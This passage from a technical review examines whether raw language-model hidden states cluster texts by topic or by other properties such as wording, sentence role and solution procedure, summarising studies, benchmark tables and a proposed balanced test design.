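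SimCSE's result here does not necessarily contradict the MTEB benchmark, where the version trained on copies scored about a point below raw BERT on clustering. A model can find many small groups of related texts, each with a coherent list of words, and still match broad labels poorly. Training on copies encourages such fine distinctions. The two tests also used different numbers of clusters, and Zhang, Fang and colleagues cleaned the texts before computing the vectors, which removes much of their style. Their result is good evidence about the word lists but weak evidence about whether SimCSE sorts documents by topic.

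### Clustering words instead of documents

Raw states do even better when the goal is to group words. In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) skipped pooling and assigned each token to a cluster. They used 1,000 Wikipedia articles with 1.2 million tokens, removed very common and very rare words, and clustered the remaining hidden states using k-means with cosine similarity. They scored each cluster by how often its 20 most frequent words occurred near each other in New York Times articles.

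BERT's clusters were as coherent as LDA's topics with 50 and 100 topics, and more coherent with 500. GPT-2's last layer gave poor topics that repeated the most common words in the collection, but the two layers before it worked much better and also beat LDA with 500 topics. RoBERTa failed in all three layers tested. Some of its clusters held only variants of one word, such as "game", "games" and "Game", while others were too general.

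Thompson and Mimno had expected GPT-2's last layer to fail because it is extremely anisotropic, which matters for a method based on cosines. Another possible explanation is that the last-layer state mainly serves to predict the next word, while the cluster's name comes from the current word.

Clustering words is easier for raw hidden states than clustering documents. The hidden state of "guitar" represents one word in its context and isn't averaged with the rest of the text. BERT is trained to predict missing words, so words that fit in similar contexts tend to get similar states, and many of these words are related in meaning. Dropping common words before clustering also removes many markers of style. Finally, the score is higher when the words in a cluster are related, and the method groups related words directly.

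Raw states, however, evidently group words by grammar as well as by subject. The clusters could separate "land" as a noun from "land" as a verb, which is useful, but some collected years or prepositions. A cluster's top words also mixed parts of speech less in BERT (median score 0.86) and GPT-2 (0.73) than in LDA (1.11).

Token clusters can still describe a document through counts of how many of its tokens fall in each cluster. A document can then have several topics, whereas BERTopic normally assigns it to one. Thompson and Mimno used such counts to show that firearms and intellectual property had become more prominent in US Supreme Court opinions since 1980. They did not test whether documents with similar counts shared a topic label.

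### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that coherence is a weak test of vectors. In *A comparative study of transformer-based embeddings for topic coherence*, Ding, Rapaka and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger networks give better topics by running BERTopic with seven networks, ranging from 22 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to eleven collections. They concluded that size hardly matters. But only the smallest network, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had contrastive training, so the study also compares contrastively trained embeddings with raw states from the other six.

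| Vectors | Twenty Newsgroups | AG News | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (contrastive) | 0.669 | 0.849 | 0.493 |
| BERT | 0.682 | 0.842 | 0.519 |
| RoBERTa | 0.665 | 0.846 | 0.519 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.680 | 0.837 | 0.510 |

The contrastive model had the highest C_V on only one of the ten collections where it was scored. Even RoBERTa, which did badly with k-means, scored about as well as the rest. Contrastive training may still be useful for topic modelling, because Ding and colleagues don't report agreement with labels. They also removed common words and punctuation before computing the vectors. BERTopic's small clusters may even out the scores further, since a few similar documents are enough to give a cluster a list of related words.

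Grootendorst's own results support this. On Twenty Newsgroups, BERTopic had an NPMI coherence score of 0.173 with Doc2Vec, a method from 2014, and 0.166 with the contrastively trained MPNet model, though Doc2Vec scored far lower than MPNet on Donald Trump's tweets. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), the model with the highest coherence had a negative silhouette score, meaning its clusters overlapped.

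Agreement with labels can separate models much more clearly. When Fujita and colleagues changed the embedding model in TopiCLEAR, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and a small E5 model had nearly equal AMIs on Twenty Newsgroups (0.588 and 0.586), but not on Reddit comments (0.462 and 0.323). Coherence and label agreement can also be highest at different numbers of topics. On Twenty Newsgroups, AMI was highest with the true number, 20, while C_V was still rising at 40, the largest number tested. Fujita and colleagues suggest using C_V only as a first guide and then reading the topics. Anyone comparing sets of vectors should also read a sample of documents from each cluster, because the word lists can look right even when the documents do not.

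### Choosing the grouping with an instruction

People may want to group a collection by properties other than topic. Embedding models that accept instructions learn to give the same text a different vector for each instruction. In the four-text example, an instruction to group by topic should enlarge the topic values relative to the style values, and an instruction to group by style should do the opposite.

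In *Lend Me Your Eyes*, Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) tested instructions on 2,144 New York Times articles labeled by topic and by the country where the events took place. They clustered the articles once for each property and combined the two V-measures in a harmonic mean. The smallest Qwen3-Embedding model scored 55.9 without an instruction and 68.4 when the instruction named the property.

They also found a way to add instructions to embedding models that don't accept them. A separate chat model processes the article, followed by a question such as where the events happened. Just before it answers, its attention is spread over the words of the article in proportions w(n), which depend on the question. For an embedding model with mean pooling, the new vector is

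e = Σ w(n) x(n),

where x(n) is the embedding model's own state for token n and the weights add up to 1. This raised the score of the MPNet embedding model from 56.7 to 66.3, although that model never received the question.

A linear probe could identify the country with 94 to 96% accuracy from the original vectors of all five embedding models tested. The new weights changed that accuracy by less than a point, but the V-measure for country rose by 15 to 27 points. The original vectors already contained the country, but other differences between the articles had dominated the distances between vectors.

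*Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact without recomputing any vectors. A language model labels about 3,000 sample texts according to the instruction. A contrastive loss then trains a linear map to bring texts with the same label together, and the map transforms every stored vector in the collection. This can work only if the vectors already encode the property that the labels describe.

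*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns the instruction into a question and uses the hidden state from which the model would predict the first word of its answer. The team trained Llama-2 7B on about 200,000 questions with short answers, without a contrastive loss. The trained model scored 64.65 on the New York Times articles, against 50.07 for an E5 model without instructions. On Twenty Newsgroups, its V-measure was 52.33, against 47.94 for E5. This is further evidence that next-word prediction can produce topic clusters if the next word is about the topic. With other questions, the same model grouped restaurant and shop reviews by the product reviewed or by how detailed they were.

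Instructions work less reliably for style. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark built around library catalogue categories, found that models followed search instructions about subject to a useful degree, but not instructions about a text's form or intended audience. This may be because the labels for form are harder to recover, since even trained classifiers did far worse on 133 genres and forms than on 21 subjects. An embedding model that groups well by topic may therefore need labelled examples, not just a different instruction, to separate abstracts from chats.

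## Testing what the raw states are grouped by

Linear probes recover topic from the raw states of many language models, so when k-means doesn't group texts by topic, the most likely reason is that other properties account for more of the distance between them. Researchers have proposed several, including wording, a sentence's role in a text, and the procedure a model follows to solve a problem. The evidence for each is weaker than the evidence that topic is present, because the experiments held topic fixed, tested much finer distinctions, or used vectors that discard most of what a hidden state encodes.

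### Why next-word prediction should encode topic

Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, give a theoretical reason to expect topic in the states of a next-word model. They start with an idealised text whose words could appear in any order without changing its probability. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem states that its words behave like independent draws from a hidden source θ. The best prediction of the next word is then

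p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ.

In a topic model such as LDA, θ is the document's mixture of topics. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore act as if it were inferring that mixture from the words so far.

Suppose every document is about either medicine or law, with equal probability. "Patient" makes up 4% of the words in medical documents and 1% in legal ones, while "court" makes up 1% in medical documents and 4% in legal ones. The probability that the first word is "court" is then 2.5%. If the first word is "patient", the document is medical with 80% probability, and the probability that the next word is "court" falls to 1.6%. A second "patient" lowers it to about 1.2%. A network can predict these probabilities only if its hidden state changes with the evidence about topic.

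The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover the topics from the state, and it assumes exchangeable text, which real text is not. The next word often depends much more on the last few words than on the topic, so a last-token state can support the right prediction while barely reflecting the topic. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues reply that topic depends little on word order, so the assumption may still be a fair approximation for topic.

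### How well probes recover topics

They first tested the idea on artificial documents that met the assumption exactly. They used an LDA model with five topics and a 1,000-word vocabulary to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each, then trained a small transformer on them to predict the next word. A linear probe on the transformer's states identified the main topic of 82.8% of documents when one topic tended to dominate each document, and 70.5% when the mixtures were more even. LDA, which has the right structure built in, reached 87% and 79.6%.

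A plain table of word vectors, trained directly on the topic labels, did almost as well as LDA. The words alone are therefore enough to identify the topic, and the probe might have learned the link between words and topics itself instead of finding it in the transformer's states. To check this, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues generated five sets of documents, each from a different topic model, and trained a transformer on each set. Probes worked well only on documents from the topic model that the transformer had been trained on. If the transformer had only given each word a distinct vector, a probe should have worked on all five sets.

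For real text, they trained LDA on Twenty Newsgroups and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained probes to predict LDA's topic mixtures from the states of pretrained networks. The table shows how often the probes and LDA agreed on the main topic, as a percentage.

| Network | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText, 20 topics | WikiText, 100 topics |
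|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

The right baseline is the network with random weights in the last row, rather than the 5% that uniform guessing among 20 topics would score. Even without training, a network gives different words different vectors, so its states reflect which words a text contains. Training adds 34 points to GPT-2's score on the newsgroups and 29 on WikiText. The probe also identified the topic more accurately at positions in a document where the network predicted the next word better, even after a correction for position.

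LDA's topics are summaries of word counts, so the probes measure agreement with another model rather than with human labels. Even so, comparing GPT-2 with BERT suggests that more recoverable topic information doesn't guarantee better clusters. GPT-2's states gave slightly better probe results on both collections, but its domain clusters were much less pure than BERT's in Aharoni and Goldberg's test.

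Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used the main fields of arXiv papers as human labels. They took the last-token states of the papers' abstracts from 11 next-token models. For each of the 15 pairs among six fields, they fitted a linear classifier to test whether a flat boundary could separate the two fields. In each model's best layer, average accuracy ranged from 96.68% for the smallest GPT-2 to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. Computer science and electrical engineering were the hardest pair to separate.

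Wider vectors make such boundaries easier to find, whatever the vectors encode. With twice as many texts as dimensions, a flat boundary would separate randomly assigned labels about half the time. Some of the improvement with model size may therefore come from width alone. Width can't explain the result for GPT-2, which has only 768 dimensions for thousands of abstracts per field. The paper describes the fields as linearly separable clusters, but Saglam and colleagues used the labels to find the boundaries. K-means doesn't use labels, so it might still miss the fields, as it does in the four-text example.

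### Probe scores and clustering scores in one benchmark

In MTEB, Muennighoff and colleagues tested the same models on classification and clustering. On classification, which uses a trained linear classifier, BERT's raw states averaged 61.66 and the MPNet embedding model averaged 65.07, a gap of 3.4 points. On clustering, the gap was 13.6 points. The difference between these gaps suggests, but does not establish, that contrastive training leaves the information almost unchanged and mainly rearranges the distances.

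But most of the 12 classification datasets have nothing to do with topic. Their labels include star ratings, emotions and whether a comment is toxic. The individual results give a different picture from the average:

| Dataset | What the labels mark | BERT | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic Conversations | Toxic or not | 70.00 | 60.86 |
| Amazon Counterfactual | Counterfactual statement or not | 74.25 | 65.27 |
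| Amazon Polarity | Positive or negative review | 71.33 | 67.13 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 65.35 | 70.72 |
| MTOP Domain | Subject of a request, such as weather | 82.63 | 92.08 |
| Massive Scenario | Theme of a request, such as music | 64.28 | 76.01 |
| Banking77 | Purpose of a banking query | 63.41 | 81.86 |

MPNet leads by 9 to 12 points on the two datasets whose labels are closest to topics, and by 18 on the banking queries. BERT leads by about nine points on toxicity and on counterfactual statements. The average gap is small because MPNet's gains on subject matter are averaged with its losses on other properties. Contrastive training seems to make subject matter easier for a classifier to use as well, and some other properties harder.

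This weakens the claim that only the distances change. It doesn't show that raw BERT lacks the information, because the classifier stops after at most 100 steps and may not make full use of directions with little variance. The requests are only a few words long, so the results may not carry over to articles. Accuracy and V-measure are on different scales, so subtracting one gap from the other isn't meaningful.

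Tests that use both methods on the same texts and labels are better evidence. Luo and Chatziafratis ran such a test on news articles, but they used embedding models. Raw states seem to contain topic information, but other features usually outweigh it, and it may also be somewhat harder to extract.

### Wording

One candidate for what outweighs it is shared wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three short texts: an anchor a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that reuses many of the anchor's words but means something else. A layer passes if

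dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, d), dist(p, d)),

so the two texts with the same meaning must be the closest pair. If distances were random, this would happen one time in three.

The anchors, paraphrases and distractors came from two collections, CounterFact and SugarCrepe++. In CounterFact, the distractor usually names another person or thing. For example, the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from" has the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". SugarCrepe++ consists of image captions, and its distractors change an object, an attribute or a relation, such as turning open pizza boxes into closed ones. The models were raw and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, which is built from Gemma 3.

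Raw states often placed the anchor nearer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. Averaging over tokens generally worked better than taking the last token, especially on CounterFact. This fits the earlier evidence on pooling, since the anchor and distractor above both end in "from" and the paraphrase ends in "to". With averaged states, results dipped in the middle layers and recovered later. Instruction tuning helped only in the second half of the network.

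The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact. On the captions, they did fairly well when the main object changed but had difficulty when attributes or relations changed. Shared wording therefore affects embedding models too, though less, and their remaining errors involve details that matter little for topic. For example, captions about open and closed pizza boxes have the same topic. Vectors organised purely by topic would fail the test because the anchor, paraphrase and distractor would all be close together.

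Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify each token from its own hidden state. These worked best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network, where the wording errors were most common. If the errors arose simply because the states preserve each word's identity, they should be most common where the probes work best. The researchers suggest that the middle layers re-encode the text, suppressing its surface form before its meaning is fully organised.

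Their results on MTEB give another reason to doubt that wording prevents topic clusters. Scores for classification, search and sentence similarity dipped in the middle layers, much like the triplet results, while clustering scores tended to rise unevenly with depth. If the same wording effect also limited clustering, its scores should have dipped in those layers too.

One of their experiments does involve broader subject matter. For 500 news articles, they had a language model write a decoy that reused the article's words without conveying its topic. In 64% of cases, the decoy scored at least as high as the real summary on BERTScore, which is based on the cosine similarity of token states. This shows that shared words can strongly affect a comparison between individual tokens, but BERTScore matches each token with its closest counterpart and doesn't form one vector per text.

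Wording is also hard to test against topic because the two overlap, as the scores for shared words in Goel and colleagues' comparison showed. A representation dominated by distinctive words would therefore cluster by topic moderately well, while one dominated by pronouns, punctuation and sentence openings would not. The triplet tests don't distinguish between these two kinds of wording.

### The role of a sentence

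Raw states may also encode what a sentence does in a text, such as giving background or reporting a result. In *Less Mature is More Adaptable for Sentence-level Language Modeling*, Sancheti, Dale and colleagues (2025) turned each sentence of a passage into one vector and trained a small transformer on the resulting sequences. The tasks were to put shuffled sentences in order, label each sentence of a scientific abstract by its role, and decide whether a passage supported a claim.

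Averaged raw BERT states performed better on these tasks than vectors from Sentence-BERT or SimCSE. On scientific abstracts, even BERT's first layer was more useful than Sentence-BERT for ordering sentences. Sentence-BERT did better than that layer on everyday stories, perhaps because its training data came from general sources.

Sancheti and colleagues then compared performance on these tasks with other test results for the same models. Performance on labelling sentence roles had a rank correlation of 0.60 with results on probes of discourse properties, such as a sentence's position in a passage, and −0.17 with MTEB scores. For ordering scientific sentences, the correlation with MTEB scores was −0.53. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that training that improves MTEB scores can make a sentence's position and role harder to recover,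 much as it made toxicity harder to recover in the classification results.

The raw states may therefore be grouped by sentence role rather than topic, but the experiment doesn't show whether sentences with the same role lie close together in the raw vectors. The transformer was trained on labelled data, so it could use role information in any direction, however little variance that direction had.

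### Solution procedure

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a grouping other than topic. An approach is a reusable procedure, such as checking every case or isolating one variable. The same approach can solve a geometry problem and an algebra problem, and two algebra problems may need different approaches.

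They tested eight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: three Qwen2.5 models tuned to follow instructions, three Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and two from Mistral. Each model solved the same 3,800 problems from five sources. The sources divide their problems into 19 subject labels in all, with 200 problems per label. After a model had written its solution, the researchers ran the full text through it again and recorded three numbers for each component of the network:

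size = average of |h| over the solution's tokens and the component's coordinates,

root mean square = square root of the average of h² over the same values,

importance = size × ‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖.

Here h is an output value of the component. The gradient measures how much a small change in the component's weights would alter the model's error in predicting its own solution. Joining these numbers across all components gives the solution's signature. Goudarzi and colleagues scaled the signatures to length 1, reduced them to 20 dimensions, scaled them again and ran k-means for each model and source. They tried every k from 5 to 12 and kept the one with the best silhouette score.

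The 40 combinations of model and source produced 225 clusters. A cluster counted as topic-pure if more than 70% of its problems had the same subject label.

| Source | Subject labels | Clusters | Topic-pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1 | 43 | 100% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (generated exercises) | 5 | 54 | 51.9% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 2 | 42 | 26.2% |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 5 | 46 | 2.2% |
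| MATH (competition problems) | 6 | 40 | 0% |
| All | 19 | 225 | 36.9% |

For comparison, they clustered the same solutions by their TF-IDF-weighted word counts. Of these clusters, 81.8% were topic-pure, and the ARI with the subject labels was 0.38, compared with 0.10 for the signatures.

GSM8K has only one subject label, so all its clusters are pure by construction. Excluding them lowers the share of pure clusters for the signatures to 22.0%. The word-count figure also includes GSM8K clusters. With 5 to 12 clusters for each of the eight models, the corrected share for word counts must lie between 68% and 78%, which is still far above the share for the signatures.

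#### Evidence that the clusters follow procedure

Low agreement with topic doesn't show what the states in each cluster have in common. Goudarzi and colleagues first compared the clusters' silhouette scores with those of 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. The real clusters scored higher in all 40 cases. This is a weak test, because k-means is designed to make compact groups and would outscore random groupings even on points with no natural clusters. On MATH, the best k for all eight models was 5, the lowest value allowed, so the states may not form five natural groups.

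In the second, more informative check, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five followed one specific procedure. Generic descriptions such as "algebraic manipulation" and labels that merely restated the subject didn't count. Claude passed 82.2% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77.3%. For control groups of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and source, the rates were 6.2% and 11.2%.

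One of the passing clusters contained problems labelled precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. In all five solutions, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left. Another passing cluster came from GSM8K, where topic labels can't separate the problems. Its solutions computed a series of quantities and then combined them.

The choice of control groups may exaggerate the contrast. The five solutions nearest a centre are the most typical members of one cluster, while the controls are random solutions from several clusters. A fairer control would use the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster built from word counts. Solutions with similar words often follow similar steps, so the judge might also pass those groups. Goudarzi and colleagues report no judge scores for them.

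#### Changing the procedure and keeping the problem

In a third test, the researchers wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, along with prompts that requested different valid procedures. The shift rate is the share of problems for which the requested procedures were in at least two clusters. Paraphrase invariance is the share of paraphrases that stayed in the same cluster as the original problem.

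The first measure applies to a whole set of prompts and the second to one prompt at a time, so they are not opposites. The last column makes them more comparable by estimating how often an original problem and its two paraphrases would fall into at least two clusters if each paraphrase moved independently.

| Model | Shift rate | Paraphrase invariance | Estimated shift from paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
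| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

For every model, changing the procedure moved the solutions more than changing the wording of the question did, although the difference was small for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Seven of the eight models met the paper's own criteria, and Mistral 7B failed because its clusters were too sensitive to paraphrases. This is the best evidence in the paper that the signatures respond to what the model does. But a new procedure also changes the length, format and vocabulary of the solution, and any of these could affect the signature. The test also keeps the topic of each problem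 the same, so it doesn't show whether procedure affects the signatures more than topic does.

#### What the signatures leave out

A more basic objection is that the signatures are not hidden states, because they record the size of each component's output but not its direction. In the four-text example, the absolute values of the coordinates are always 1, 3 and 20, so every text has the same mean absolute value, 8, and the same root mean square, about 11.7. Such signatures would not distinguish a medical abstract from a law chat, even though the vectors encode both topic and style.

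Language models often encode a property such as topic as a direction, which the method removes, so a low match with topic is unsurprising. Real signatures can still carry some information about topic because they cover many components and include gradients. They may retain more information about procedure because procedure affects which components are most active and how predictable the solution is.

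The comparison with word counts has the same problem in reverse, because TF-IDF keeps a separate coordinate for every word and so detects subject vocabulary well. The comparison includes neither an embedding model nor averaged hidden states. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title: the sizes of a model's activations and gradients vary with the kind of solution it writes. We can't tell from it whether k-means on the raw states of the same solutions would recover topic, procedure or neither.

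### Sentence clusters in an agent's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered raw hidden states in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small text grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers averaged the layer-15 states over each sentence of that reasoning, sampled 25,000 sentences, reduced the vectors to 100 principal components, scaled them to length 1 and ran k-means with 12 clusters.

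Some clusters did follow the stages of the work. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move, to find when its preferred move stopped changing. After the choice settled, three clusters became more common, by 5.6 to 12.8 percentage points. These clusters contained more sentences about solving the problem or stating an answer. Clusters associated with reading the grid became rarer. One cluster made up 14.0% of the sentences at the moment the choice settled, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same pieces of reasoning.

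Overall, though, the clusters matched the stages poorly. Each sentence had a label for its function, such as reading the grid, solving or concluding. The normalised mutual information between these labels and the clusters was 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1. Having more clusters than labels lowers this score, but 12 equal clusters nested perfectly within four equal categories would still score about 0.72. Labelling errors may explain some of the low score, because gpt-oss-20b assigned the labels itself and was unreliable at recognising sentences that checked earlier work. Okcu and colleagues sensibly refer to the clusters by number rather than by meaning.

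They also tried HDBSCAN, which classed 77.1% of the sentences as noise. Most sentences evidently don't belong to dense, well-separated groups, at least under the settings used. K-means divides them into 12 clusters anyway, so a study that reports only k-means clusters can easily make such data look more organised than they are.

Every sentence in this experiment is about the same kind of grid, so topic hardly varies. If the clusters partly follow the stages of the work, that may simply be because little else differs between the sentences. The same model might group sentences mainly by topic if half of them were about medicine.

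### A test that would separate the explanations

Finding out which property dominates requires texts in which topic, procedure and style vary independently. For example, a test set could cover five topics, five procedures and five styles, with 20 texts for each of the 125 combinations. A chat message that estimates a drug dose would then share its topic with a formal report comparing two vaccines, and its procedure and style with a chat message that estimates a court fee.

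These 2,500 texts are balanced, so a perfect grouping by style would have an ARI of almost exactly 0 with topic and with procedure. Each property has five values, so k = 5 suits all three, though larger values of k are worth testing too. Several people or models should write the texts, since one writer's habits could blur the styles. Readers should check that they can recover all three labels.

The raw and contrastively trained vectors should use the same network, layer and pooling rule. Training one contrastive version on copies would show how far training corrects distortions without any information about topic. A second version, trained on pairs that share a topic but differ in procedure and style, would also be useful. Goudarzi and colleagues' signatures can be computed for any text, so including them would directly test whether the paper's result depends on discarding direction. Word-count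 vectors would show how much of each grouping depends on vocabulary.

After running k-means several times on each set of vectors, one would score the clusters against all three sets of labels. A balanced collection also allows a measurement that doesn't depend on k-means. Write m for the mean of all vectors and m(t) for the mean of the texts on topic t. The share of the spread that topic accounts for is

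share(topic) = Σ ‖m(t) − m‖² / Σ ‖x − m‖²,

where both sums run over all texts and t is the topic of text x. The formula for procedure and style is the same. In the four-text example, it gives 10% for topic and 90% for style. With 2,500 texts and five groups, random labels would give about 0.16% on average, so even a small real effect would stand out.

Linear probes should accompany these scores and be tested on combinations of topic and style that were absent from their training data. For instance, a topic probe could be trained on medical reports and legal chats, then tested on medical chats and legal reports, where it would fail if it had learned style instead of topic.

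| Result for the raw states | Likely explanation of poor topic clusters |
|---|---|
| Topic probe accurate, procedure has the largest share | Procedure outweighs topic |
| Topic probe accurate, style has the largest share | Style outweighs topic |
| Topic probe accurate, all three shares small | Other differences dominate, such as wording, length or a few directions of very high variance |
| Topic probe much worse than for the contrastive version | The raw states also make topic harder to extract |

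The third result is a serious possibility, because González-Márquez and colleagues' experiment with copies suggests that part of what dominates raw states is specific to each network. Such distortions may not correspond to any simple property of the text. Removing the top few principal components and measuring the shares again would help identify this case. If the share for topic rose sharply in one network and hardly at all in another, it would be a mistake to look for a single answer to what raw states are grouped by.
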